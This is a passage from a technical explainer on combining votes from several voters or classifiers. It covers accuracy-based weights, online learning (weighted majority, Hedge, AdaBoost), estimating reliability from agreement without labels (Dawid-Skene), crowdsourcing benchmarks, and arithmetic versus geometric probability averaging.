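Even so, a rough formula can come close to the optimum. With the 90% voter and the four 60% voters, weighting by 1/error produces a tie, 10 to 10, when all four disagree with the strong voter. Settling those ties by a coin toss gives 89.5% accuracy, half a point below the best. The exponential formula needs an answer key to choose η well. With η = 5 it reaches 90%, but with η = 1 its weights are so similar that it reproduces plurality's 78.6%.

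Log loss causes a different problem, because it mixes accuracy with calibration. Consider three voters on two-option questions:

- One is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence. Its log loss is 0.50.
- One is right 80% of the time and always states 99% confidence. Its log loss is 0.93.
- One is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Its log loss is 0.61.

The two voters with 80% accuracy deserve equal weight in a hard vote, but weighting by 1/loss gives the overconfident one about half as much weight as the other, and less than the voter with 70% accuracy. The overconfident voter's loss is 0.93, of which 0.50 comes from being right only 80% of the time and 0.43 from bad calibration. In the earlier three-network example, a loss of 1.4 need not mean that a network is inaccurate. A network that is right on 80% of questions would have about that loss if it gave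 the correct option a probability of only 0.001 whenever it was wrong.

A voter can also have a low log loss because it reports low confidence when it is unsure. Suppose a voter is certain and right on 60% of questions and guesses at 50% confidence on the rest. It is right 80% of the time, but its log loss is only 0.28. Hard votes don't record which answers were guesses, and a single weight per voter cannot recover that information. A group that has an answer key and combines hard votes should therefore measure accuracy directly. Log loss is more relevant when the rule also uses the voters' probabilities.

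### Weights from a short record

An answer key is finite, so it gives only an estimate of each voter's accuracy. If a voter gets k of m test questions right, the obvious estimate is k/m, and the log-odds weight becomes ln(k/(m − k)). This weight can be very inaccurate when m is small. For example, a voter with 60% accuracy gets five out of five questions right about 8% of the time, and the formula then gives that voter an infinite weight.

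One of two alternatives that Berend and Kontorovich study is the weight k/m − 1/2, which is finite even after a single test question. For weak voters it is nearly proportional to the log-odds, but it never exceeds 1/2, so it gives very accurate voters too little weight. They conjecture that, if the accuracies were known exactly, using p − 1/2 would never lower the vote's accuracy by more than 1/16 compared with the optimal weights.

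The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how common each level of accuracy is among voters. With a prior from the beta family, which has two parameters α and β, the weight is

ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

Setting α = β = 1 treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A voter who got five out of five answers right then has a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, and a voter who got one out of one right has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. This rule is optimal if the prior is correct. Without a prior, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

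They compared the rules in two simulations with five voters, averaging over 100,000 trials. In the first, they chose the accuracies to make the gap between p − 1/2 weights and optimal weights as large as possible. The plug-in log-odds weight did worst of the three with very few test questions per voter but became the best at about 13. In the second, they drew accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and the Bayesian rule, which used the correct prior, was always the best. The plug-in weight overtook k/m − 1/2 only at about 60 questions per voter. Majority rule scored 50% in this simulation, but the setting is unusually unfavorable to it because, on average, half the voters are worse than chance.

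Proving that a particular group is reliable takes much more data. Berend and Kontorovich give a test that a group can apply to its own record, with a limit on how often the group will pass the test and then answer wrongly. For five voters with m questions each, that limit is 5/√m. A 5% limit requires 10,000 questions per voter, and the voters pass only if their measured accuracies are around 96%. The limit is conservative, so the weights may work well with far less data than the proof requires.

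Bai and colleagues are more optimistic about estimation errors. Many sets of weights produce the same decisions, so accuracy changes in steps as the weights change. Abramowitz and colleagues note that five voters allow only seven distinct weighted majority rules. A small error in a weight therefore often leaves every decision the same, although it can matter when two sides have nearly equal totals.

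Bai and colleagues also prove that a group's expected accuracy, calculated from unbiased estimates of its voters' accuracies, matches its real accuracy on average. They also prove a limit on how much accuracy the group loses by relying on estimates. If the estimates for four voters are 80%, 75%, 70% and 60%, and each is within five points of the truth, the group can expect to be right 84.5% of the time. By their formula, knowing the exact accuracies would add at most five points. In their numerical examples, overestimating a voter seemed to do more harm than underestimating one.

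"Unbiased" has a strict meaning here. Among voters whose estimated accuracy is 70%, for example, the average true accuracy must be 70%. Raw scores on a short test usually fail this condition because voters with perfect scores are partly lucky. A Bayesian estimate with the right prior meets the condition.

### Knowing only who is better

A group may know which voters are more accurate without knowing by how much. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues study this case in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, for independent voters who are all at least as good as a coin toss. Their main rule counts votes in order from the most accurate voter to the least, and chooses the option that had the largest lead at any point in the count. If the votes in order are A, A, B, B, B, A leads by two after the second vote and B never leads by more than one, so A wins despite having fewer votes.

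The rule guards against the worst case, in which the option it rejects is far more likely than the one it chooses. Halpern and colleagues prove that in this worst case, the voters near the top of the list are always almost perfect and the rest guess at random. Only the margin among the top voters then matters, and because the number of good voters is unknown, the rule checks every possible cutoff. A simpler rule, which takes a majority among roughly the top two-thirds of voters, has the best worst-case guarantee of any rule that gives each rank a fixed weight.

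When they drew ten voters' accuracies evenly between 50% and 70%, the running-count rule was right 76.1% of the time. Weighting by exact accuracies gave 76.7%, and majority rule, with ties broken against the least accurate voter, gave 74.6%. Knowing the order of the voters' accuracies was therefore nearly as useful as knowing the exact figures, but neither improved much on majority rule. The order is less useful when one voter is much more accurate than the others. For the 90% voter and the four 60% voters, the running-count rule reaches 81.5%, compared with 78.6% for plurality and 90% for log-odds weights.

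Voters can also be ranked without an answer key. Halpern and colleagues ranked state polls from the 2016 US presidential election by how recent they were, and used them to predict whether a candidate's result would be above or below the polling average. With all the polls, the running-count rule was right for Clinton in 83.3% of states and majority rule in 74.5%. With only the polls from October onwards, majority rule did slightly better than the running-count rule, at 88.2% against 86.3%. So much of the benefit of ranking for Clinton came from giving less influence to old polls, which could simply have been dropped.

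### Learning weights from revealed answers

Other methods update the weights as the correct answers arrive. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) introduced one in which every voter starts with a weight of 1 and the group chooses the option with the larger total weight. The group then learns the correct answer. If the group was wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every voter who was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.

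The proof of its guarantee is short. When the group errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the update reduces the total to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. After M group mistakes, the total is at most n·((1 + β)/2)^M. If the best voter has made m mistakes, that voter's weight is still at least β^m, and the total cannot be smaller than this. Solving for M gives

M ≤ [ln n + m·ln(1/β)] / ln(2/(1 + β)).

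With β = 1/2, if the best of five voters makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the group makes at most 246. This holds for any sequence of questions, however correlated or biased the voters are.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each weight by β^loss after every round, which is the exponential formula with η = ln(1/β). In the same example, if the group follows one voter at random each time, with probabilities proportional to the weights, it makes at most about 120 mistakes in expectation. To get this bound, the group must know in advance that the best voter will make at most 100 mistakes, and set β accordingly.

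Both guarantees compare the group with its best single voter, which can be a low standard. Suppose there are nine independent voters, one who is right 72% of the time and eight who are right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. Hedge's weights depend on total loss, and the gap in total loss between the best voter and the others keeps growing. With a fixed β, the group eventually follows the best voter almost always, so it is right 72% of the time. The log-odds weights would stay nearly equal.

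AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduce in the same paper, creates its voters as well as weighting them. It starts with a set of labelled examples, all equally important, and repeats these steps:

1. Train a weak classifier on the examples, taking their current importance into account.
2. Measure its error ε, the share of the total importance on examples it gets wrong.
3. Give it a voting weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε).
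4. Multiply the importance of the examples it got right by ε/(1 − ε), so that the next classifier concentrates on the others.

The voting weight has the same form as the log-odds, but ε is the classifier's error on the reweighted examples, not its ordinary error rate. After the fourth step, the classifier's error on the new weighting is exactly 1/2, so an identical copy would add nothing. This lets AdaBoost work without assuming that its voters are independent.

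Freund and Schapire prove that the combined vote's error on the labelled examples is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all rounds, where ε is the weighted error of each round's classifier. If every classifier has an error of 40%, each round multiplies this bound by about 0.98, and 226 rounds bring it below 1%. The training method must keep finding classifiers that beat chance on the reweighted examples, which get harder. A further argument bounds the error on new examples by limiting how complex the classifiers are and how many of them the vote combines.

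The group can use the weights from either algorithm on questions without answers, provided that the voters remain about as reliable. But neither algorithm can set the weights if answers are never revealed. The weighted-majority algorithm needs the correct answers to determine whose weight to reduce, and AdaBoost needs them to calculate ε and to determine which examples to give more importance. The votes alone cannot supply this information. On two-option questions, reversing every correct answer and changing every accuracy p to 1 − p would leave the pattern of votes exactly as likely as before. Any substitute for a measured loss therefore requires further assumptions about the voters.

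## Estimating reliability from agreement when no answers are known

Without an answer key, a group can't measure its voters' losses, so any weights have to be based on something else. The usual choices are a network's loss on its own training examples, a voter's stated confidence, and how often the voter agrees with the group. All three can mislead, but agreement is the most useful, because if voters err independently, how often they agree with one another is enough to work out how accurate each of them is.

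### Substitutes for a measured loss

A neural network's training loss is its error on the examples it learned from. A network that has memorised 500 photographs has a training loss near zero, even if it does little better than chance on new ones. Deep networks also tend to memorise false labels, as Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) point out in *crowd-hpo*, a benchmark of methods for learning from crowd workers' labels. Training losses are also hard to compare across networks, because a network trained on clear photographs may have a lower loss than a better network trained on blurred ones.

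A voter's stated confidence is a good guide only if the voter is calibrated, and checking calibration requires an answer key. Meir, Amir and colleagues note in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation* that relying on workers' reports of their own accuracy often gives poor results.

Measuring a voter's reliability by agreement with the group is circular, because each voter helps choose the answer used as the standard. In the earlier panel of five voters with 70% accuracy, the three who always vote alike decide every result, so each of them agrees with plurality 100% of the time. Each of the other two agrees with it only when that voter and the bloc are both right or both wrong, which happens on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. Weighting by agreement therefore gives the bloc's members the most weight, although all five voters are equally accurate. If the other two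 were right 90% of the time, they would still agree with plurality on only 66% of questions. Leaving out a voter's own vote doesn't solve the problem, because each member of the bloc still has two others on the panel who always vote the same way.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an exact relation between accuracy and agreement. For a network and a reference group that each give one answer to two-option questions, it is

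accuracy − agreement rate = e − 2s,

where e is the reference group's error rate and s is the share of questions that both get wrong. Agreement equals accuracy when the network shares exactly half of the group's errors, and overstates it when the network shares more. A member of the bloc shares all of them, so e − 2s is 0.3 − 0.6, and an agreement rate of 100% overstates the voter's accuracy by 30 points. The group can't calculate this correction without knowing e and s.

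### Accuracy from three agreement rates

Comparing voters in pairs avoids using the group's answer as the standard. Write each vote as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, and write the correct answer t in the same way. Voter i's vote is then t·x(i), where x(i) is +1 if the voter is right and −1 if the voter is wrong. The average of x(i) is p(i) − (1 − p(i)), or

a(i) = 2p(i) − 1,

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect voter.

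Multiplying the votes of voters 1 and 2 gives t²·x(1)·x(2). Since t² is always 1, the unknown answer drops out. If the voters err independently, the average of the product is a(1)·a(2). The group can measure this average without an answer key, because the product is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree. Call the average c(1,2), which is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Three voters give three equations:

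c(1,2) = a(1)·a(2), c(1,3) = a(1)·a(3), c(2,3) = a(2)·a(3).

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only voter 1:

a(1)² = c(1,2)·c(1,3)/c(2,3).

Suppose the three voters have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, which the group doesn't know. It sees only how often they agree:

| Pair | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

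The formula gives a(1)² = 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, so a(1) = 0.8 and voter 1's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% and 60% for the other two. With log-odds weights based on these accuracies, voter 1 outvotes the other two combined, and the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 83.4% under plurality. So a label-free rule can beat plurality if the voters are independent.

The single agreement rate between two voters is not enough to determine both of their accuracies. Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and for some conditions only an autopsy would settle who was ill, as *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) explains. Two tests on one group of patients yield three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: how common the disease is, and each test's error rates on the sick and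 on the healthy. Bayesian methods can still produce estimates, but part of the information then comes from the prior.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that label-free estimates for two-option classifiers can converge on the true accuracies, given standard independence assumptions and enough unlabelled questions. The number of questions needed can be very large. With 600 questions, an agreement rate near 54% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If voters 2 and 3 happened to agree on 52% of them, the formula would put voter 1's accuracy at 107%.

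Estimating reliability from agreement is much harder when voters are weak. Two voters with 55% accuracy agree 50.5% of the time, half a point above chance, and it takes about 40,000 questions for that difference to equal two standard errors. With an answer key, 400 questions would separate one such voter from a coin toss by the same margin.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, extend the formula to k options, assuming that a voter who errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. They define N(a,b) as (k − 1)/k times the amount by which the agreement rate of voters a and b exceeds 1/k. For a voter who is better than chance,

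p(i) = 1/k + √(N(i,a)·N(i,b)/N(a,b)).

To avoid dividing by a number near zero, the method takes a and b to be the two other voters whose N(a,b) is largest in absolute value. If the third-best voter's distance from chance halves, the guarantee requires at least 64 times as many questions, although the method may work with far fewer.

### The reversed solution

The formula gives the square of a(1), so a(1) could be 0.8 or −0.8. If it is −0.8, the signs of the other two must change too, and the voters' accuracies are 10%, 30% and 40%. Voters with these accuracies would also agree with one another on 66%, 58% and 54% of questions. If the group picks the wrong solution, it reverses everyone's votes and is right 10% of the time instead of 90%. More votes don't help, because both solutions fit any number of them equally well.

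Every label-free method must therefore assume that the voters are, on the whole, better than chance. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, choose the solution in which the voters' average accuracy is above one half. Their main theorem shows that, without this assumption, the estimated answers approach either the truth or its reverse.

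The assumption still allows some voters to be worse than chance. If the accuracies were 90%, 70% and 40%, voter 3 would disagree with each of the others more than half the time. Solving the equations would show that voter 3 is worse than chance, and its log-odds weight would be negative.

With more options, voters can be wrong in more ways. If each voter can have a different error rate for every pair of options, any permutation of the options' names fits the votes equally well. Zhang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by dividing the voters into three groups and assuming that, in each group, the average voter picks the correct option more often than any particular wrong one.

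### Dawid and Skene's method

The best-known label-free method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 as a way to combine doctors' diagnoses. It estimates the answers and the voters' error rates together:

1. Start with a provisional answer to every question, such as the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct and estimate how common each option is. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) gives the formula, which is the option's average probability over all the questions.
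3. Estimate how often each voter gives each answer when a particular option is correct. These rates form a table, the voter's confusion matrix.
4. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each option on each question. Multiply how common the option is by the rate at which each voter gives the answer they gave when that option is correct, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
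5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new probabilities until the numbers settle, then choose the most probable option for each question.

The third step corrects for a voter's bias. The earlier voters who lean towards "yes" are right on 95% of "yes" items and 40% of "no" items. Given their confusion matrices, a "no" from one of them changes the odds by a factor of 8, and a "yes" by only about 1.6.

The voters' accuracy rates can be estimated without an answer key. Suppose eleven of these voters judge an unlimited supply of items, half of each kind. If the method starts from the majority's answers, its first estimates are 83% accuracy on "yes" items and 60% on "no" items. These are poor because the majority labels most "no" items "yes". Six more rounds bring the estimates to 93% and 43%, and further rounds move them towards the true 95% and 40%. The estimates then give the same cut-off as before,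 ten "yes" votes out of eleven, which raises the group's accuracy from the majority's 62.3% to 93.4%. The method works because items fall into two clusters by their share of "yes" votes, one around 95% and the other around 60%, even though plurality labels both clusters "yes".

Each round makes the observed votes more probable under the estimated rates, but the process can settle on estimates that are not the best. Gao and Zhou point out that if a round estimates a voter's accuracy at exactly 100%, the method treats that voter's answers as certain, and later rounds can only confirm the estimate. They avoid this by keeping every estimated accuracy slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%. Zhang and colleagues instead start from estimates based on how three groups of voters agree, and prove that one more round then gives a nearly optimal result if there are enough voters and questions.

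Gao and Zhou also compare the method with majority rule in two extreme cases. In one, a few perfect experts vote alongside many people who guess at random. With five experts and 96 guessers, the majority is right only about 70% of the time. But the experts always agree with one another, so Dawid and Skene's method can identify them and give them nearly all the weight.

In the other case, majority rule does better. Half the voters are right 80% of the time on a common kind of question and guess on a rare kind, and the other half do the reverse. Because the rare questions hardly affect anyone's overall record, the method rates the second half as guessers and gives their votes little weight, even on rare questions. Majority rule counts everyone, and its error rate falls exponentially as the group grows. If only 100 of 10,000 questions are rare, the method's errors on them barely lower its total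 score.

### Crowdsourcing benchmarks

Much of the real-world evidence comes from crowdsourcing, in which paid workers label the same items and researchers compare the combined labels with known answers. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on five data sets. The last two columns show error rates:

| Task | Options | Votes per item | Plurality | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 2 | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
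| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 2 | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of web search results | 5 | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

Dawid and Skene's method made fewer errors every time, although the bird data set has only 108 items, so the gap there is 12 errors against 26. Starting from the majority's answers worked about as well as the more elaborate start, differing by at most one point. Some other label-free methods did much worse than plurality. Two of them had error rates of 40% and 49% on the sentence task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods make idealised assumptions that the data don't meet.

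In *Truth Inference at Scale*, however, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) found that most existing methods, including those that use confusion matrices, had lower average accuracy than plurality on ten real data sets. The best earlier method beat plurality only narrowly. Li and colleagues argue that label-free methods help when there are three or fewer votes per item or when many workers are careless or hostile. Practical data sets usually have five or more votes per item and mostly good workers, so plurality leaves few errors for other methods to correct.

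The number of votes can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' data sets also had about five or more per item. With 39 votes per bird, plurality was still wrong on almost a quarter of the items, which suggests that many workers were making the same mistakes. When nearly all the workers are good, estimating their error rates helps less, and the estimates can be inaccurate. A confusion matrix for five options has 20 independent rates, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen labels per worker.

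Li and colleagues' own method was the only one that beat plurality by a statistically significant margin. It weights each worker by roughly 1/loss, but measures the loss against the group's inferred answers, then updates the answers and weights in turn. This is circular in the same way as measuring agreement with the group. The formula limits the effect by adding some imaginary past answers to every worker's record, which keeps a short run of luck from producing a huge weight, and by never letting a worker's weight fall below 1. The method therefore adjusts plurality only cautiously, which is probably why it did well in groups of mostly good workers.

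Benchmark scores can also depend on true answers that the rule is not supposed to have. Herde and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of methods that train neural networks on crowd labels, and found none that systematically tuned the methods' settings with the noisy labels alone. On one set of news articles, tuning with true answers moved one method from ninth place to first and the previous leader to fifth. But their own experiments, with 13 methods and 35 data sets, showed that criteria computed from noisy labels can also find good settings.

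### Algebraic evaluation

Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, solves the three-voter problem for voters whose accuracy depends on the correct option. Three voters can produce eight patterns of votes on a two-option question. Let P be the share of questions on which A is correct, let p(i) be voter i's accuracy on those questions, and let q(i) be the voter's accuracy on the rest. If errors are independent, the pattern A, B, A has frequency

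P·p(1)·(1 − p(2))·p(3) + (1 − P)·(1 − q(1))·q(2)·(1 − q(3)).

The other seven patterns have similar formulas. Since the frequencies add up to 1, only seven of the eight equations are independent, which matches the seven unknowns. The equations reduce to a quadratic equation for P with two solutions, the true one and its reverse. Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the solution with the higher total accuracy.

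The experiment used four small neural networks, each with 416 parameters, that predicted from census records whether a person had a job. To make their errors nearly independent, Corrada-Emmanuel trained them on different records and gave each one three different features. The paper breaks down the votes of three of them on 20,000 records, including 2,000 people without a job:

| Rule | Errors |
|---|---|
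| Majority rule | 3,003 |
| Algebraic evaluation | 1,720 |
| Always answering "has a job" | 2,000 |

Majority rule did worse than always answering "has a job". Algebraic evaluation estimated that 8.9% of the people had no job, close to the true 10%, so it answered "no job" only when all three networks did. The networks agreed on "no job" for 568 records and were right about 424 of them, which accounts for the method's whole gain over that baseline. The networks were trained on labelled records. Corrada-Emmanuel also tried about 100 ways of dividing up the features, and measuring how independent the resulting errors are requires labels too.

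The method includes a check for correlated errors. On a finite test, P is a ratio of whole numbers, and if errors are exactly independent, the quadratic equation must give such a ratio. An irrational solution therefore proves that the errors are not exactly independent. But real errors hardly ever are, and all of Corrada-Emmanuel's experiments gave irrational solutions, even though the correlations were small and the estimates useful. An estimate below 0 or above 1 is a more serious warning. The check can also miss correlated errors, because some correlated voters produce rational solutions.

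### Distance from other voters

Meir and colleagues use a simpler measure, a voter's average distance from all the others. On two-option questions, the distance between two voters is the share of questions on which they disagree. If a voter has error rate f, the average error rate is μ and errors are independent, the voter's expected distance is

f(1 − μ) + (1 − f)μ = μ + (1 − 2μ)f.

When the voters' average error rate μ is 20%, a voter whose error rate is ten percentage points higher than another's is six points further from the rest. When μ is 50%, distance is unrelated to a voter's error rate, and when μ is above 50%, the most accurate voters are the furthest from the rest.

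The three voters with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% have average distances of 38%, 40% and 44%. These distances rank the voters correctly but are far too close together. Meir and colleagues' algorithm for rankings estimates each voter's error rate by subtracting half the group's average distance, which here gives about 18%, 20% and 24%. The resulting log-odds weights are so similar that the group follows the majority and is right 83.4% of the time, while the three-voter formula reaches 90%. However, this is a severe test because each voter's distance is averaged over only two others. Distance also has the advantage of working for answers such as rankings.

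In the experiments, groups of ten people ranked four images, for example by the number of dots or the height of a building. Weighting by distance never did noticeably worse than equal weights in the published comparisons, while more complex methods sometimes did much worse. The gains varied widely. For the building heights, weighting made no difference when the group added up ranks, but cut the error by roughly 40% when it counted each option's head-to-head wins.

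Distance from the crowd is a poor guide to reliability when the crowd shares a mistake. In an example from Meir and colleagues, the true order is A, B, C, but nearly everyone answers A, C, B. One voter answers B, A, C, which puts one pair in the wrong order, and another answers C, B, A, which gets all three pairs wrong. Both differ from the crowd on two pairs, so they get the same weight. Meir and colleagues also acknowledge that a group of workers can raise their own weights by submitting similar answers.

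### When voters share errors

The three-voter formula has the same weakness. If voters 1 and 2 are copies of one network with 70% accuracy and voter 3 is independent and equally accurate, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with voter 3 on 58% of questions. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for voter 3.

Less obvious copying may leave no trace in the votes. Suppose three people rely on the same source, which is right 60% of the time, and each independently misreads it on 10% of questions. Their votes look exactly like those of three independent voters who are right 90% of the time, because the source takes the place of the correct answer in every equation. Their real accuracy is 58%, but every method in this section would estimate it at 90%, and adding questions would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

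A fourth independent voter makes some violations visible. Four voters have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, and independence requires c(1,2)·c(3,4) to equal c(1,3)·c(2,4). Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 80% of questions and every other pair agrees on 58%. The two products are 0.096 and 0.026, so some of the voters must share errors. The votes don't show which ones:

| | If 1 and 2 share errors | If 3 and 4 share errors |
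|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of voters 1 and 2 | 70% | 89% |
| Accuracy of voters 3 and 4 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that 1 and 2 are right when they both oppose 3 and 4 | 36% | 97% |

If the two options are equally common and each voter is equally accurate on both, every pattern of votes has the same probability under both explanations. But the explanations imply opposite answers when the group splits two against two. Methods that model dependence between voters need further assumptions to distinguish between such explanations.

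Facts about the questions can supply some of the missing information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical constraints, such as the rule that an item can belong to only one of several categories. If one classifier labels an animal a bird and another labels it a mammal, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. But a constraint reveals an error only when the answers violate it. If every classifier labels a bat a bird and none labels it a mammal, the answers are consistent, so the constraint does not reveal the error.

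## Averaging probabilities and counting rankings

A group needs many questions, and voters whose errors are independent, to estimate its voters' reliability from agreement. With a single question, it can instead ask each voter for a probability for every option or a ranking of the options. Averaging and ranked rules use this extra information without an answer key or a record of earlier votes. Whether the extra information improves the answer depends on how well the voters' probabilities and lower choices track the truth.

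### What averaging guarantees

Suppose voter i gives the correct option a probability of p(i), and let P be the average of these probabilities. The voter's log loss on the question is −ln p(i), and the averaged forecast's is −ln P. The graph of the logarithm never rises above its tangents, so the tangent at P gives, for every voter,

ln p(i) ≤ ln P + (p(i) − P)/P.

Averaging over the voters removes the last term, because the p(i) average to P. The average of ln p(i) is therefore at most ln P, which means that

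−ln P ≤ average of −ln p(i).

The averaged forecast's log loss is never above the voters' mean log loss on any question, however weak, biased or correlated the voters are. For example, if two voters give the correct option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their mean log loss is 0.65, while their average forecast of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51.

For squared error there is an exact formula, in which the group's error equals the voters' mean error minus their spread:

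(1 − P)² = average of (1 − p(i))² − average of (p(i) − P)².

This follows from writing 1 − p(i) as (1 − P) − (p(i) − P), then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because the deviations p(i) − P average to zero. In the example, the mean error is 0.25 and the spread is 0.09, so the group error is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

With two options, the spread is the same whichever one is correct, so the group can measure it without an answer key. The group then knows exactly how much more accurate the averaged forecast is than its average voter, but not how accurate either one is. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because a voter who moves further from the truth may increase the spread but will increase the mean error by more.

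These guarantees depend on the loss being convex, which means that the loss of an average forecast never exceeds the average of the individual forecasts' losses. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that with a convex loss, the expected loss of an averaged forecast never rises as members join, provided that nothing distinguishes the members in advance. Log loss and squared error are convex, but the rate of wrong choices, which matters most to a group that has to pick one option, is not.

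### Better forecasts and wrong choices

Three voters on a two-option question are enough to show the difference:

| | Probability of the correct option | Log loss | Squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 | right |
| Voter 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 | right |
| Voter 3 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | wrong |
| Mean of the voters | | 1.34 | 0.41 | |
| Averaged forecast | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.34 | wrong |

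Averaging reduces both losses, as it must, but picks the wrong option. Plurality picks the right one by two votes to one. If every question went like this, only a third of the individual answers would be wrong, but the averaged forecast would be wrong every time. The contrast can be greater in larger groups, where one voter who is certain of the wrong option can overrule 49 voters who each give the right one 51%. A majority vote can be wrong only if at least half the voters are, so its error rate is never more than twice the voters' average error rate.

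Averaging has a looser guarantee. It can choose wrongly only if P is at most one half, which means a log loss of at least 0.69. The share of wrong choices is therefore at most the voters' mean log loss divided by 0.69. If the voters' mean log loss is 0.2, for example, the averaged forecast is wrong on at most 29% of questions. But the group needs an answer key to calculate its mean log loss.

Adding members doesn't solve the problem. Mattei and Garreau study groups whose members' forecasts come independently from one source. They prove, under some technical conditions, that the error rate on a question eventually falls as the group grows if an unlimited group would get that question right, and eventually rises if it would get it wrong. They illustrate this with a small neural network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless growths, switching off different random parts of it for each forecast.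 As they averaged more forecasts, the log loss fell steadily, but overall accuracy followed no clear trend.

### When confidence helps

When probabilities are averaged on a two-option question, each voter's weight is the distance between its probability and one half. A voter at 99% has a weight of 0.49 and a voter at 70% has a weight of 0.20, while plurality weights them equally. Averaging should therefore do better than plurality when more confident voters know more.

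Suppose three independent voters each behave like the earlier one, who was certain and right on 60% of questions and guessed at 50% confidence on the rest. Each is right 80% of the time, and their plurality vote is right 89.6% of the time. Averaging their probabilities gives the right answer whenever at least one of them knows it, and half the time when none does, for an accuracy of 96.8%. Plurality does worse because two unlucky guessers can outvote the one voter who knows.

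Suppose two independent voters are each right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence, while a third answers "yes" to everything with 99% confidence. Half the correct answers are "yes". The first two can shift the total probability by at most 0.40 from an even split, but the third shifts it by 0.49, so the third always decides the average and the group is right 50% of the time. Under plurality the third voter has only one vote, and the group is right 70% of the time. Adding another voter like the first two would improve the average, because three voters at 70% who agree can overrule one at 99%.

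A group that can't check calibration could limit the damage by lowering every probability above 0.7 to 0.7 and raising every one below 0.3 to 0.3. Averaging would then reach 70% in the second example and stay at 96.8% in the first. This cap still lets someone who knows outweigh someone who says 50%, but it stops the "yes" voter from outweighing two others. It would do harm if a voter who says 99% were much more reliable than one who says 70%.

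### Arithmetic and geometric averaging

A group can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. Geometric averaging multiplies the n voters' probabilities for each option, takes the nth root and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two options, this is the same as averaging the voters' log-odds.

A voter's near-certainty affects a geometric average much more than an arithmetic one. Suppose two voters give the correct option 0.9 and a third gives it 0.01. The arithmetic average is 0.60 and the geometric one is 0.48. If the third voter lowers its probability to 0.001, the arithmetic average barely changes, but the geometric one falls to 0.30. With geometric averaging, a probability of zero from one voter rules an option out, which is how one class won by default in Kuncheva's example of five classifiers.

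Geometric averaging makes sense when voters are calibrated and have independent evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies their odds if the options are equally likely beforehand. Suppose three voters give one of two options probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.12. The arithmetic average is 0.507, which favours that option, but the product of the odds is 0.74, so the other option has a 57% chance of being correct, and the geometric average chooses it. This is the log-odds rule with each voter's stated confidence in place of a measured accuracy, so it is optimal if the confidence is accurate and can go badly wrong if it isn't.

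Neither average gives the right confidence for a group of calibrated, independent voters. If three such voters all say 70%, the right confidence is 93%, but both averages stay at 70%. Taking the nth root changes the reported probability but not which option wins.

Geometric averaging also never gives the group a higher log loss than the voters' mean. The group's log loss equals the voters' mean log loss plus ln Z, where Z is the sum of the options' geometric means before rescaling. Z is never more than 1, so ln Z is never positive. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, Z is 0.78, so the group's log loss is 0.41, which is 0.24 below the voters' mean of 0.65. The reduction doesn't depend on which option is correct, so the group can again measure it without an answer key.

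### Copies and abstentions

Duplicated voters distort both kinds of average, because each copy adds weight without adding information. Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu (2023), in *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training*, simulated 24 equally accurate programs that each gave noisy scores to 20 options. Twenty of the programs shared nearly all their error, and the other four erred independently. The results are averages over 10,000 choices, on a scale where the best available option counts as 100% and the worst as 0%:

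| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| One program's scores | 85% |
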